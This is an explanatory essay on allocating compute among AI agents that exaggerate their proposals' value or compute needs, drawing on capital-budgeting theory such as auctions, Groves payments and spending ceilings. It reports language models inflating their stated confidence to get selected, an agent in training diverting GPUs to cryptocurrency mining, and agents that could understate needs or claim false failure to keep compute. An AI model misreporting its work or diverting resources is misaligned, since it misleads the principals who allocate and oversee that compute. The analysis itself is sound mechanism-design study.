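# Allocating compute among AI agents that misreport the value of their own proposals

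## Why agents overstate the value of their proposals

Compute is the processor time that AI systems use to train, run and carry out experiments. When several AI agents (programs built on a language model that plan and act over many steps) share a supply of compute, its owner, called the principal, decides whose work goes ahead. Each agent submits a proposal and a report stating what the project should be worth, how likely it is to succeed or how much compute it needs. The agent usually knows more about its plan than the principal does, and it has a reason to exaggerate if larger claims bring more compute.

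Firms have long had this problem with managers who ask headquarters for capital, and most of the theory comes from research on firms. The problem is newer among AI agents, but the conditions for it already exist. In *RSI Arena* (2026), an experiment in automated AI research, ten agents shared a cluster of 64 graphics processors (GPUs). Each could hold up to 16 at a time, so together they could have asked for 160, and the platform charged every GPU-hour to the budget of the agent that used it. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a far larger deployment, with some ten thousand research agents. A few hundred of these write proposals for a share of one pool of compute credit, three AI judges score each proposal, and the highest-ranked ones receive grants. One small call drew close to a hundred proposals, since writing one takes an agent almost no effort. The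 pool cannot fund them all. A richer principal would still have to choose, since even Google's own researchers queue for chips, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026).

### One block, three agents

Suppose the principal has one block of 1,000 GPU-hours to allocate. The block costs about $3,500 at $3.49 per GPU-hour, the median rental price used in *Athanor* (2026), a study of automated model training. Agents A, B and C each need the whole block. A's project is worth 80 points to the principal, B's 60 and C's 40, where points are whatever unit the principal uses to compare projects. Each agent knows the value of its own project, but the principal knows none of these values. The agent that gets the block also gains a private benefit of 20 points, whatever its project is worth to the principal. The other two gain nothing. Each agent can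 claim that its project is worth anywhere from 0 to 100 points.

If the principal funds the highest claim and all three agents tell the truth, A wins and the principal collects 80 points. But B gets nothing by claiming 60 and could gain 20 by claiming 81. A would then do well to claim 82, and C has just as much reason to exaggerate. Any claim below 100 can be beaten by a higher one, so all three claim 100. With three identical reports, the principal can do no better than choose at random, which brings it (80 + 60 + 40) / 3 = 60 points on average.

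Marking the claims down does not help the principal rank the proposals. If three agents each claim a value of 100, and the principal subtracts 40 from each because it knows that agents exaggerate, it has three claims of 60. The average is right, but the proposals are still tied. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, note the same problem in a general model where values run from 0 to 1. Unless the principal checks, they write, "each agent would claim to have type 1", where a type is whatever an agent privately knows about its value to the principal.

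### Value to the principal and value to the agent

"Value" has two meanings here. The proposals are worth 80, 60 and 40 points to the principal. Compute is worth 20 points to the agent that receives it, regardless of its project's quality. Ben-Porath and his co-authors give two examples. A town may want the new hospital without caring whether another town would use it more, and a startup wants the venture capitalist's money whether or not it is the best investment.

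How much an agent wants the block doesn't matter in their model or in the example, where a private benefit of 2 points would lead to the same three claims of 100, because exaggeration carries no penalty. It starts to matter once the principal penalizes false claims, since an agent will risk a small penalty for a large benefit. The principal can also learn only so much from an agent's eagerness, because the block's value to the agent can differ from its value to the principal. If the two values are unrelated, giving the block to the agent that wants it most is the same as giving it away at random, as Ben-Porath and colleagues point out.

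In corporate finance, the wish to command more resources regardless of return is called empire building. *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko, 2018) models headquarters as the principal and a division manager as the agent. Only the manager sees which projects come up and how good they are, and she gets a private benefit worth some fraction of a dollar from every dollar invested. Headquarters still needs her reports. Malenko cites a 1975 survey in which fewer than a fifth of the projects at a typical large American firm began at the central office.

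Some direct evidence suggests that finance chiefs recognise this pattern. *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* (Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes, 2024) reports a 2010 survey of 115 chief financial officers at Western European firms with several lines of business. About 71% agreed that division managers knew more about their businesses than headquarters did, and 56% agreed that managers preferred to run large divisions with more capital. Just over half said that the cash-flow and value forecasts in proposals were too high. Only 11% thought that managers would work harder if they ran their divisions as independent companies, so these officers were far more concerned about managers' ambition than about a lack of effort. These are the impressions of one side, and the survey did not check them against the firms' accounts.

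### Misreports and mistakes

A forecast can be too high without being a lie. Hoang and colleagues mention two explanations for inflated forecasts, that managers gain from them and that managers are overconfident. In the example, suppose B reports 100 for a project worth 60. This is a strategic misreport if B believes the value is 60, but an honest forecasting error if B believes it is 100. The principal loses the same amount either way, but incentives can only change what B reports. If B is mistaken, even a scheme that made it perfectly truthful would still produce a report of 100. This matters for AI agents because *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) found that six language models were poor at forecasting both their chance of success and their use of compute. For now, the example assumes that A, B and C know their own values exactly.

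Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, separated strategic overstatement from error. Six agents, built on three language models, each offered material in answer to a search query, and a coordinator could select two. The researchers froze each agent's answer, evidence and first statement of confidence, then asked the same model for its confidence again. Telling the models that selection brought a benefit raised their stated confidence by 0.218, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a neutral repeat of the question. Because the answers were unchanged, this rise came from the promised benefit. Of the eligible agents, 95.8% stated enough confidence to cross the selection cutoff.

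This is good evidence that language models exaggerate when someone tells them they will benefit from it, but weaker evidence about agents that must work out for themselves how much they gain from being selected. In the neutral repeat, where nothing was at stake, the second report still differed from the first by 0.185 on average, so a single number from a language model is only a rough measure of its belief, even when the model has no reason to distort it.

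### Overstating the compute needed

An agent can also misstate how much compute its project needs, though its incentive for doing so is different. If the agent's private benefit grows with the size of the grant, as it does for Malenko's manager, an agent that needs 600 GPU-hours gains by asking for 1,000. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (2025) lists GPUs among the resources whose users may misreport demand in this way.

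*Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026) considers a planner who applies the rule that would be best if every agent were honest. Under this rule, agents gain most from exaggerating their requests when the resource is moderately scarce. They gain little when supplies are very short, because the planner cuts large requests anyway, or when supplies are plentiful, because every agent already gets all it needs.

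An agent can also understate how much compute it needs. Suppose the principal ranks proposals by points per GPU-hour. A's project yields 80 / 1,000 = 0.080 and B's yields 60 / 1,000 = 0.060. If B claims to need only 700 GPU-hours, its figure rises to 0.086 and it outranks A. B can then ask for the other 300 once the run is half-finished and the principal is reluctant to abandon it. To isolate misreports of value, the example assumes that all three agents need 1,000 GPU-hours and that the principal knows this.

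### Truthful mechanisms and the revelation principle

A mechanism is a rule, announced in advance, that turns the agents' reports into a decision. It is truthful, or "incentive compatible" in economics, if each agent does best by reporting what it believes. *Dynamic Incentive Mechanisms* (Parkes, Cavallo and colleagues, 2010) singles out a strong form of this property, in which reporting truthfully is best whatever the other agents report, so an agent doesn't need to guess what its rivals will do. In the weaker form, reporting truthfully is best only if the others are truthful too.

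Besides allocating compute, the principal can use transfers and audits. A transfer is anything of value other than compute that passes between the principal and an agent in either direction, such as a payment or a fee. An audit is a check on whether a report was true, which uses resources and may be imperfect.

By the revelation principle, a principal can achieve the same outcomes with a truthful mechanism, which asks agents directly for what they know and makes truth their best answer, as with any rule under which agents choose their reports to suit themselves. This includes rules that let agents exaggerate and then correct for it. To convert such a rule into a truthful one, the principal works out what each agent would report under it and builds that calculation into a new rule. Each agent states its true figure, and the new rule replaces it with the report the agent would have chosen,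 so the outcome is the same as before. An agent can't gain by lying to the new rule, because that would only replace its best report under the old rule with a different one.

The standard proof does not cover mechanisms with audits, so Ben-Porath and his co-authors give a separate argument for their own model and reach the same conclusion.

Applying the construction to "fund the highest claim" produces a lottery. Every agent would have claimed 100, so the new procedure replaces every report with 100 and picks a winner at random. The lottery is truthful, since no agent can gain by lying, but it still earns the principal only 60 points. Truthful reports are therefore easy to get if the principal is willing to ignore them. It is harder to use them to recover some of the 20 points between the lottery and the best choice without losing more than that in the process.

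The principal can remove the incentive to lie by paying 20 points to each agent that goes without the block, but this overspends. Every agent then ends up with 20 whether or not it gets the block, so none has a reason to lie and the principal can safely fund A. But the principal has paid 40 points to B and C, which leaves it with 80 − 40 = 40, less than it would have had from the lottery. Those 40 points are an information rent, which is what the principal gives up to agents because they know something it does not. If it had known the three values, it would have funded A and paid nobody.

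### Reward and penalty for an AI agent

A firm's transfers to its employees are mostly wages and bonuses, and its heaviest penalty is dismissal. A principal with AI agents needs substitutes for these. The closest substitute for money is credits, an internal currency that agents can spend only on compute. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) discusses special currencies for AI agents, which could be convertible into ordinary money and so help their holders secure a compute budget. Credits can motivate an agent only if it will have a use for compute later.

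In Malenko's model, headquarters can respond to high spending by tightening later spending limits. A principal could do the same with an AI agent, provided the agent still exists when those limits apply. In the deployment that Asaria and colleagues describe, the agents that write proposals keep a stable identity, a dated record of their projects and a reputation that designers can choose to show to the judges. An agent that exists for only one task has no future budget or reputation to protect.

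Training reward, by contrast, is a number that a training procedure uses to adjust a model so that behaviour that scored well becomes more frequent. A low score for a false report changes how the model behaves later, but it does not restrain the agent writing a proposal now unless earlier training has already taught it to report accurately. Replacing an agent with another model, which resembles dismissing an employee, deters only agents that act to avoid it. Among other agents, replacement gradually removes those that exaggerate most. Whichever of these the principal uses, an agent can lose no more than its credits and its prospects.

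All this assumes that an AI agent has a private benefit, which it can have without wanting anything in the way a manager does. If the agent acts for a team that wants its project to run, the team's interest is the private benefit. The platform may also attach advantages to selection, such as the exposure, query quotas and influence over the final decision that Zhou and colleagues list. An agent with its own task may treat compute as useful because it helps with almost any goal. Training can also teach an agent to overstate its proposals. If reward depends on finished experiments, runs in which the agent obtained compute will tend to score higher, and training will reinforce whatever it wrote in those proposals, including any exaggeration. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that an agent in training diverted GPUs to cryptocurrency mining although no prompt had asked for it. The incentive probably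 varies a good deal between systems, and an agent with no private benefit would have no reason to overstate anything.

A language model also may not have one fixed valuation for a mechanism to elicit. Its preferences can shift with its prompt, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, because of this, the best-known family of truthful payment rules fails under some assignment of prompts. The theorem does not show that a principal will encounter such an assignment. A principal can hold the prompts constant while it collects reports if it writes them itself, but not if it takes proposals from other people's agents.

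### Five families of mechanism

Corporate finance, accounting and auditing theory offer five ways to make exaggeration less attractive. The principal can charge for compute, so that an agent gives something up when it wins. It can set spending ceilings or a hurdle rate, which is the minimum return an agent must promise to get a proposal funded. It can audit claims before or after it hands over the compute, and penalise false ones. It can give each agent a running budget, so that drawing heavily for one proposal leaves less for the next. Finally, it can tie an agent's reward to realised value, which is the funded project's worth as the principal later measures it.

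## Charging agents for compute

Suppose the principal auctions the block of 1,000 GPU-hours, and A, B and C pay in credits that they could otherwise spend on later work. For simplicity, assume one credit is worth one point to every agent.

If the winner paid its own bid, each agent would bid less than the block was worth to it and try to guess the lowest bid that would still win. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Parkes and colleagues give the example of a hockey ticket worth $900, $1,000 and $400 to three bidders. The bidder who values it at $1,000 wins and pays $900, the smallest amount they could have bid and still won.

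### Why truth is the best bid

A's best bid is the block's true value to it, whatever B and C bid. Suppose the block is worth 60 points to A, which cannot see the other bids. If A bids 60, it wins whenever the best rival bid is below 60, and it pays that rival bid. Bidding 70 instead changes the result only if the best rival bid is between 60 and 70. If it is 65, A wins but pays 65 for something worth 60. Bidding 45 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between 45 and 60. If it is 50, A loses a block it could have had for 50 and misses a gain of 10. In every other case the change makes no difference, because A's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays.

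A truthful bid, though, shows only what the block is worth to the agent, not what the project is worth to the principal.

### What the three agents bid

| What an agent gains from winning | A bids | B bids | C bids | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A private benefit of 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | A random winner pays 20 |
| A private benefit of 20 and half the project's value | 60 | 50 | 40 | A wins and pays 50 |
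| The same, but B's private benefit is 40 | 60 | 70 | 40 | B wins and pays 60 |

If the agents care only about their private benefit of 20, all three bid 20 and the principal has to draw a winner at random. The bids are truthful, but the principal learns nothing about the projects from them, so the funded project is worth 60 points on average, as in the lottery.

Suppose the principal also promises the winner half of its project's realised value. That adds 40 points to A's bid, 30 to B's and 20 to C's. A wins, pays 50 and has a net gain of 10 points. The principal has funded the best project.

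This result depends on the agents having similar private benefits. If B's private benefit is 40, B bids 70 and wins, even though its project is worth 20 points less than A's. With a half share, the difference in project value gives A only a 10-point advantage in the bidding, so A loses whenever B's private benefit exceeds its own by more than 10. A larger share would help, but when B's private benefit is 40, even promising the winner the project's full value would only tie the bids at 100.

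If the principal knew the private benefits, it could calculate each project's value from the agent's bid. For A, it would subtract the private benefit of 20 from the bid of 60 and double the remainder to get 80. Without that knowledge, it can't tell whether B's bid of 70 comes from a 60-point project with a private benefit of 40 or a 100-point project with a private benefit of 20.

In much of the early theory, division managers had no stake in how headquarters divided a resource. *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation*, a 1982 article, calls this a flaw, because headquarters could then simply ask the managers what they know.

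### Groves payments

The second-price auction is one case of a more general payment rule. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, considers a firm whose head divides a resource among subunits using information that only their managers have. If each manager simply keeps the subunit's profit, a manager may do better by sending false information, because the head's decision depends on it. Groves's solution is to make each manager's total payoff equal to:

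own value + the value that everyone else should get, going by their reports − a constant

The principal chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Since an agent can't influence the constant, it wants the allocation that maximises its own true value plus the others' reported values. If the agent reports truthfully, the principal maximises this same sum. A lie can only lead to an allocation where the sum is the same or lower.

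The constant determines who pays whom. If it were zero in the second row of the table, the principal would have to pay B and C 60 points each, because A's reported value is 60, and would spend 120 points to fund a project worth 80. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism avoids this by setting the constant at the value the others could have had if the agent had wanted nothing. Each agent then pays the loss it causes the others, which may be zero.

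Suppose there are two blocks of compute, and agents A, B and C each need one and bid 60, 50 and 40. A and B win. Without A, the other agents' winning bids would total 50 + 40 = 90. With A, they total 50, so A pays the difference of 40. B also pays 40, because the others' winning bids would total 100 without B and total 60 with it. If A instead needed both blocks and bid 100 for the pair, it would displace B and C and pay 90, the sum of their bids. With a single block, the rule is equivalent to a second-price auction.

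### Divisions of a firm

*Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm* (Groves and Loeb, 1979) turns this payment into a way to evaluate division managers. Headquarters makes the decision that would be best if every report were true. It then judges each manager on her division's realised profit. If her report changed the decision, headquarters subtracts the profit that the other divisions lose as a result, calculated from their own reports.

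Suppose A, B and C are divisions whose projects would earn 80, 60 and 40, ignoring private benefits. A gets the block, which would otherwise go to B, so A's manager scores 80 − 60 = 20. B's and C's managers score 0. If B's manager claimed 100, B would get the block instead of A, but she would score 60 − 80 = −20 because the score uses what her project really earned.

A simpler alternative is to share the firm's total profit among all the managers. Groves notes that this requires less information from the head, but one manager's bad decision then lowers everyone's pay. According to Cohen and Loeb (1984), in *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard*, a manager under profit sharing does best by reporting truthfully only if the other managers do too, whereas under Groves's scheme truthful reporting is best whatever the others report. Groves and Loeb had assumed that managers don't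 shirk. Cohen and Loeb found that if managers dislike effort, profit sharing can encourage a manager to misreport so that her division's capital changes and she can work less. A version of Groves's scheme still works when there is no uncertainty, but only if headquarters maximises profit before it pays the managers' rewards.

### The competitive hurdle rate

The same idea works when firms evaluate capital projects by their rate of return, as they usually do. *Controlling Investment Decisions* (Dutta and Reichelstein, 2000) studies two divisions that compete for funds when the firm can finance only one project. Each manager reports her project's internal rate of return, which is the interest rate at which the project would break even. Headquarters funds the project with the higher reported rate if that rate meets a minimum hurdle rate. It then charges the winner interest on the capital it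 uses at the "competitive hurdle rate", which is the loser's reported rate or the minimum, whichever is higher.

Suppose A and B each need $3,500 for one year to pay for the block. A's project returns 20%, B's returns 14%, and the minimum is 10%. A wins, and headquarters charges it B's 14%. A's project earns a profit of $700, the capital charge is $490, and A's manager gets credit for the remaining $210. A could have reported anything above 14% without changing that figure. If B's manager claimed 25%, she would win, but headquarters would charge her division A's 20% on a project that earns 14%, and she would show a loss of $210.

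When a project lasts several years, headquarters also spreads its cost over those years in proportion to the project's expected cash flows. The project then improves the manager's results every year if it earns more than the charge and worsens them every year if it earns less, so she has no reason to favour projects that merely look good early on.

The charge also makes a division consider what its rival could have done with the money. Johnson and Pfeiffer (2015), in *Capital Budgeting and Divisional Performance Measurement*, observe that divisions may otherwise ignore this opportunity cost when capital is scarce. They cite surveys in which firms charge their divisions, on average, substantially more for capital than it costs the firm. Competition between divisions for scarce capital is one possible reason for the difference.

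In Dutta and Reichelstein's model, managers get no private benefit from running a project. Such a benefit would cause the same problem here as in the auction. If running the project were worth as much to B's manager as $300 of measured profit, she would still be $90 ahead after the $210 loss. Her best report would be about 22.6%, and the worse project would win.

### What the incentives cost

In the second row of the table, the principal funds a project worth 80, gives A half of that and receives 50 credits. If the principal values those credits as much as A does, it ends up with 80 − 40 + 50 = 90, which is more than the project's value because A has also paid for its own private benefit. But if the credits are only entries in the principal's ledger, while A's share is real money paid to the team that runs A, the principal ends up with 40, less than the 60 it would get from a lottery.

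The principal keeps more of the value by giving away a smaller share, and it does better than with the lottery if that share is below 25%. However, the share must also be large enough to outweigh differences in private benefit. If B's private benefit were 24, A would win only with a share above 20%, so the principal would have to choose a share between 20% and 25%. To do that, it would have to know roughly how much the private benefits differ, which the bids don't show.

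*Resource Allocation Auctions Within Firms* (Baiman, Fischer and colleagues, 2007) found a similar conflict in a formal model. Each of two managers has a project to finish at a personal cost that only that manager knows. The firm auctions a resource that lowers this cost and pays a bonus for each finished project. The auction puts the resource to its best use only if the bonus equals the project's full value to the firm, and a bonus that large leaves the firm with very little.

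For example, suppose each finished project is worth 1 to the firm, the managers' costs are 0.7 and 0.4, and the resource cuts either cost by 40%. If the bonus is 1, the first manager bids 0.28, the second bids 0.16, and the first wins the resource. Both finish, but the firm pays out the projects' full value in bonuses and keeps only the auction price of 0.16. In this case the model's best bonus, chosen before anyone knows the costs, is half the project's value. With a bonus of 0.5, the first manager can finish only with the resource, at a cost of 0.42, so he bids 0.08. The second still bids 0.16 and wins, although she would have finished without it. Only one project gets done, but the firm keeps 1 − 0.5 + 0.08 = 0.58.

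The firm would have done better still by giving the resource to the first manager, but it could not have known this from the bids. Baiman and colleagues show that no other mechanism does better on average than the auction when projects are not too valuable and the resource saves only a modest part of the cost. Otherwise, a more complicated mechanism does better, and its advantage grows as the projects or the resource become more valuable.

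### Google's internal compute market

*Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes six experimental auctions that Google held for its engineering teams over several months. Google gave each team a budget in an internal currency and let teams buy, sell and trade processors, memory and disk space in different clusters. These resources previously had a fixed price.

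Teams bid for bundles of processors, memory and disk space, because processors are of little use without the other two nearby. Each team named the most it would pay for a whole bundle and could list several bundles that would serve equally well, such as the same equipment in different clusters.

A program then ran an ascending clock auction. It started each resource at a reserve price and worked out which of its bundles each team would take at those prices, leaving out any team whose cheapest bundle cost more than its limit. If teams wanted more of a resource than was available, the program raised that resource's price and repeated the calculation. It stopped when demand no longer exceeded supply for any resource, and all winners paid the same unit price for a given resource. With around 100 bidders and 100 resources, this took a few minutes.

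The reserve prices steered teams away from crowded clusters. Google set each reserve price by multiplying the resource's cost by a factor that rose with its utilisation. The factor was above 1 for overused resources and no higher than 1 for underused ones.

Stokely and colleagues rejected VCG for two reasons. Its payments are generally too hard to compute at that scale, because the principal must find the best allocation and then work out what the others could have had without each bidder. VCG also doesn't produce a single price per unit that a losing team can respond to. Groves had already noted that his prices differ from one enterprise to the next. The clock auction solved both problems, but it doesn't search for the most valuable allocation. A team that wants a large part of a cluster can also sometimes gain by misreporting, because asking for less can stop the price from rising.

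Prices rose in the crowded clusters, and some groups moved to emptier ones. Most bids were for resources in underused clusters, and most offers to sell came from overused ones. Some large teams sold their space in the most expensive clusters and left, while others paid a considerable premium to keep growing there. They chose differently because some teams would have needed more work than others to adapt their software to a new location, which the company would have found hard to judge centrally. Stokely and colleagues report significant improvements in overall utilisation, but they call the results preliminary, and no comparison group kept the old system.

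In the last three auctions, the median gap between what each winner bid and what it paid fell from 0.92% of the price to 0.25% and then to 0.09%. The mean gap was less steady, at 6.1%, 20.8% and 2.0%, because a few bids were far from the final price. The share of trades that went through was 58.9%, 88.2% and 50.0%.

The falling median shows that teams got better at predicting prices, not that they bid what the resources were worth to them. A team that valued a bundle at twice the market price and bid truthfully would have had a gap of 100%, and it is unlikely that nearly every winner valued its bundle at almost exactly the market price. Some teams also based their bids more on their expectations than on their needs. Some sellers asked for very little because they trusted competition to bring them a fair price, and some early buyers bid very low because they expected spare capacity.

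Teams also profited from price differences between successive auctions. Google responded by redesigning its internal budgeting to discourage hoarding and overestimating.

### When the payments are hard to compute

Computation is now less of an obstacle for some allocation problems. *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) presents a VCG auction for places in the queue of a language-model service. Requests that begin with the same text run faster together, so the scheduler keeps them in groups and uses the bids only to order the groups. Grouping them this way lets the auction compute all the payments in time almost proportional to the batch size. When the values of the requests were independent of one another, the auction raised their total value to users by 12% to 18.6% over a schedule that ignored bids, with almost no change in average delay.

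Approximating the best allocation is risky when the problem lacks that structure. In a simulation with AI agents' workloads, *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026) found that no agent gained by misreporting when the program computed the best allocation exactly. With 90 agents at full capacity, an approximate allocation and the same payment formula, some misreport left an agent better off than the truth in all ten runs. The proof for Groves payments requires the principal to maximise the total reported value. If the principal only comes close, an agent may be able to get a better allocation by lying.

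### What an agent must be able to lose

Charging agents works only if they have a reason to keep what they pay with. Suppose each agent receives 100 credits that expire after the auction. The agents lose nothing by spending them, so all three bid 100 and the principal must again choose among them at random. Credits that don't expire avoid this if the agents will need compute again.

The principal also must not refund the payment to the agent. If it refunds whatever A spends, the price is zero and A can bid any amount. Even a partial refund can reward misreporting. In the second row of the table, suppose the principal divides A's payment of 50 equally among the three agents. B can raise its bid from 50 to 59, still lose, and increase its refund from about 16.7 to 19.7. A refund doesn't encourage misreporting if the agent's own report can't change its size, which is why Groves could subtract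 any constant.

Agents must also trust the principal to follow the rule. After seeing bids of 60 and 50, the principal might charge A 59 instead of 50. Parkes warns in *Five AI Challenges in Strategyproof Computing* that a second-price auction turns into a first-price one if the auctioneer can't commit to charging the second-highest bid. Agents would then bid less than the block was worth to them. He suggests keeping a record of bids and outcomes so that others can check whether any agent would have done better by misreporting.

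The argument for truthful bidding also assumes that agents consider only the immediate transaction, as *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) notes. An agent with a limited budget may need to save credits for a better project later, and Harris and colleagues built a bidding program that scales down a user's bids for this reason. Bidding truthfully can also stop being the best strategy when agents form a bidding ring. If B stayed out in return for a favour, A would pay 40 instead of 50. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models bid as the theory recommends.

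Even when all these conditions hold, a bid shows only how much an agent will give up for compute. It matches the project's value to the principal only if the agent's gain rises and falls with that value. *Capital Allocation in Multi-Division Firms* (Taggart, 1983) compares charging divisions for capital with rationing it. Charging works better when managers have valuable information that is hard to pass on to headquarters, while rationing works better when managers don't see the full consequences of their investments for the firm. An example of such information is how much effort it takes to move software between Google's clusters. Taggart argues that many firms combine the two methods.

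## Spending ceilings and raised hurdle rates

Rationing works even if agents have nothing to pay with. The principal announces the most compute it will give for a result and refuses every larger request, including some for projects that would be worth the compute. It loses out on those projects, but without the ceiling every agent could ask for as much compute as its result was worth.

The idea grew out of a model that still relied on pay. In *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation*, Harris, Kriebel and Raviv assumed that a division with more of the resource can produce the same output with less effort from its manager, and that headquarters can't observe effort. Managers therefore have a reason to want more than they need. In the paper's solution, headquarters publishes a schedule of internal prices and each manager picks one. The choice determines how much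 the division receives, and the manager gets a fixed salary minus the cost of the resource at that price. In *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting*, Antle and Eppen (1985) studied a manager who keeps whatever headquarters allocates beyond what the project requires. This is closer to the case of a principal whose agents have no salary to deduct from.

### The best ceiling

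Suppose an agent proposes a project whose result is worth 800 GPU-hours, meaning the principal would give up as much as 800 GPU-hours of other work to have it. The project is equally likely to need any amount of compute from 0 to 1,000 GPU-hours. Only the agent knows how much it needs, and the agent keeps any compute left over for purposes worth nothing to the principal. The principal can see whether the result arrives. Assume for now that the agent never accepts a grant too small to produce it.

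If the principal knew the need, it would fund every project that needed less than 800 GPU-hours. That happens 80% of the time, with an average gain of 400, so the expected gain is 0.8 × 400 = 320 GPU-hours.

If the principal doesn't know how much compute an agent needs, it might agree to any request up to 800. Every agent that could finish with 800 or less would then ask for 800, and the principal would gain nothing. With a lower ceiling, c, every agent that needs c or less asks for c. The chance that an agent needs c or less is c / 1,000, and when that happens the principal gains 800 − c.

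| Ceiling | Chance of funding | Gain if funded | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20% | 600 | 120 |
| 400 | 40% | 400 | 160 |
| 600 | 60% | 200 | 120 |
| 800 | 80% | 0 | 0 |

The expected gain, c × (800 − c) / 1,000, is highest at c = 400. Raising the ceiling by one GPU-hour from there adds a 0.1% chance of funding a project with a net gain of about 400, which is worth 0.4. But the principal also allocates one more GPU-hour in the 40% of cases it would have funded anyway, an expected loss of 0.4 that offsets the gain.

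The principal can remove the incentive to misreport under this rule by asking each agent for its true need and granting 400 to every agent that reports 400 or less. An agent that needs 250 then gains nothing by claiming 390. The principal can't offer smaller grants to agents that report smaller needs, because those agents would then exaggerate their needs. Baiman, Heinle and Saouma describe Antle and Eppen's solution the same way in *Multi-stage Capital Budgeting with Delayed Consumption of Slack*, as one budget for all funded projects and one required rate of return. Giving larger requests a smaller chance of approval doesn't help in the example, because any such scheme is equivalent to drawing the ceiling at random. Its expected gain is an average of the gains from fixed ceilings, none of which exceeds 160.

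### Slack and rationing

With the ceiling, the principal gains 160 GPU-hours, half of the 320 it would gain if fully informed. Projects that need between 400 and 800 account for 80 of the lost 160, because they come up 40% of the time and would have brought in 200 on average. The other 80 goes to agents that need less than 400, which also come up 40% of the time and keep 200 on average.

Antle and Eppen call the first loss rationing and the second organizational slack, which they define as resources beyond the minimum that a task requires. A lower ceiling reduces slack but rules out more good projects. But slack also gives a manager who can keep it a reason to search harder for a profitable project, as Arya, Fellingham and colleagues (2000) point out in *Capital Budgeting, the Hold-up Problem, and Information System Design*. An agent that finds a way to do a 350-hour job in 250 hours keeps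 the 100 hours it saves if its grant is fixed at 400, but gains nothing if the grant matches its need.

A ceiling can also be expressed as a hurdle rate. In the example, a ceiling of 400 GPU-hours on a result worth 800 means the principal requires a 100% return, although it would profit from any return above zero. An agent that needs 250 GPU-hours but asks for 400 overstates its need and so understates its return, which is actually 220%.

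Dutta and Reichelstein give a general formula for the raised hurdle. Headquarters subtracts from a project's profit the extra information rent that funding it would create, and funds the project only if the result is positive. In the example, a ceiling high enough for an agent that needs 300 also gives more to every agent that needs less. Because all needs are equally likely, this doubles the amount the principal should count for that agent, from 300 to 600. The principal should therefore fund a project only if twice its need is at most 800.

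*Project Evaluation and Control in Decentralized Firms* considers projects that depend on a manager's effort as well as capital. According to the paper, the best policy rations capital if capital can replace that effort, but it need not if capital makes the effort more productive.

### What makes a hurdle hard to fake

The ceiling works because the agent has to produce the result with whatever compute it receives. A hurdle that applies only to claims would achieve nothing, because A, B and C would all still claim 100 points.

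Even a ceiling fails if agents can take the compute and deliver nothing. An agent that needs 900 GPU-hours could accept 400, spend them on its own work and report that the experiment failed. Baiman, Heinle and Saouma rule this out by assuming that an underfunded project always fails and that the contract can specify what happens when it does. This behavior is harder to rule out in research projects, because an honest agent's experiment may fail too.

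Laux (2005), in *On the Value of Influence Activities for Capital Budgeting*, proposes a different kind of hurdle, in which managers must put real work into presentations and financial analyses before headquarters approves a project. In his model, a manager's private benefit is larger when the project is better, so only a manager with a good enough project finds the work worthwhile. The requirement can also encourage managers to find out how good a project is before they lobby for it. To strengthen that incentive, headquarters may set the hurdle so high that managers give up on some profitable projects. This kind of hurdle would be difficult to copy with AI agents, because they can write a polished proposal using almost no compute. The principal would need to require work that uses up an agent's own compute, such as a pilot experiment.

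### Why performance pay doesn't remove the problem

*Capital Budgeting and Compensation with Asymmetric Information and Moral Hazard* (Bernardo, Cai and Luo, 2001) models a firm that can pay managers for performance as well as ration capital. The managers can overstate a project's quality and avoid effort that would make it more valuable. The best contract gives managers of better projects more performance pay and a lower fixed wage.

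Suppose a manager who reports a poor project gets a salary of 8. One who reports a good project gets a salary of 3, 5% of what the project earns, and a larger grant that brings a private benefit of 2. If the project is good and earns 100, reporting it truthfully gives the manager 3 + 5 + 2 = 10 instead of 8. If the project is poor and earns 40, calling it good gives her 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, which is less than the 8 she gets by admitting that it is poor.

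Firms in the model still always invest less than they would if they simply compared a project's returns with its cost. A firm can pay managers in a way that makes them truthful, but the pay required rises with the capital it hands out. At the level of investment that would be ideal with full information, the last dollar invested adds almost nothing to profit, so the firm loses little by withholding it and saves on pay. *Capital Budgeting in Multidivision Firms* (2004) finds that underinvestment generally remains when a firm has two divisions.

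The contract also makes the evidence on performance pay harder to interpret. Bernardo, Cai and Luo note that if managers with high performance pay run more valuable projects, the reason may be that better projects come with such contracts, not that the contracts made the projects better.

### Ranking proposals against each other

A principal with several agents can use one agent's request to limit another's grant. Suppose two agents could each produce the same result, still worth 800 GPU-hours, and their needs are unrelated. The principal funds the agent with the lower request, if that request is no more than 400 GPU-hours, and grants it either the other agent's request or 400, whichever is less. The winner's own request doesn't affect the size of its grant, so it does best to report its need truthfully, as in a second-price auction, but no agent has to pay anything.

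In 16% of cases, both agents need less than 400, and the principal grants about 267 on average and gains about 533. In another 48%, only one agent needs less than 400, and the principal gains 400. The principal's expected gain is therefore 0.16 × 533 + 0.48 × 400 = 277, compared with 160 with a single agent.

Here the principal wants only one result, so it has to choose anyway. In the model in *Capital Budgeting in a Multidivisional Firm* (Arya, Glover and Young, 1996), the firm has unlimited funds and every project is worth doing, but headquarters still does best by ranking projects against each other to decide which to fund. It does this to control which projects managers select, not to save capital. For AI agents, comparison should be most informative when they do similar work with the same model, because a request for 250 GPU-hours then casts doubt on another agent's request for 400.

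### What firms do

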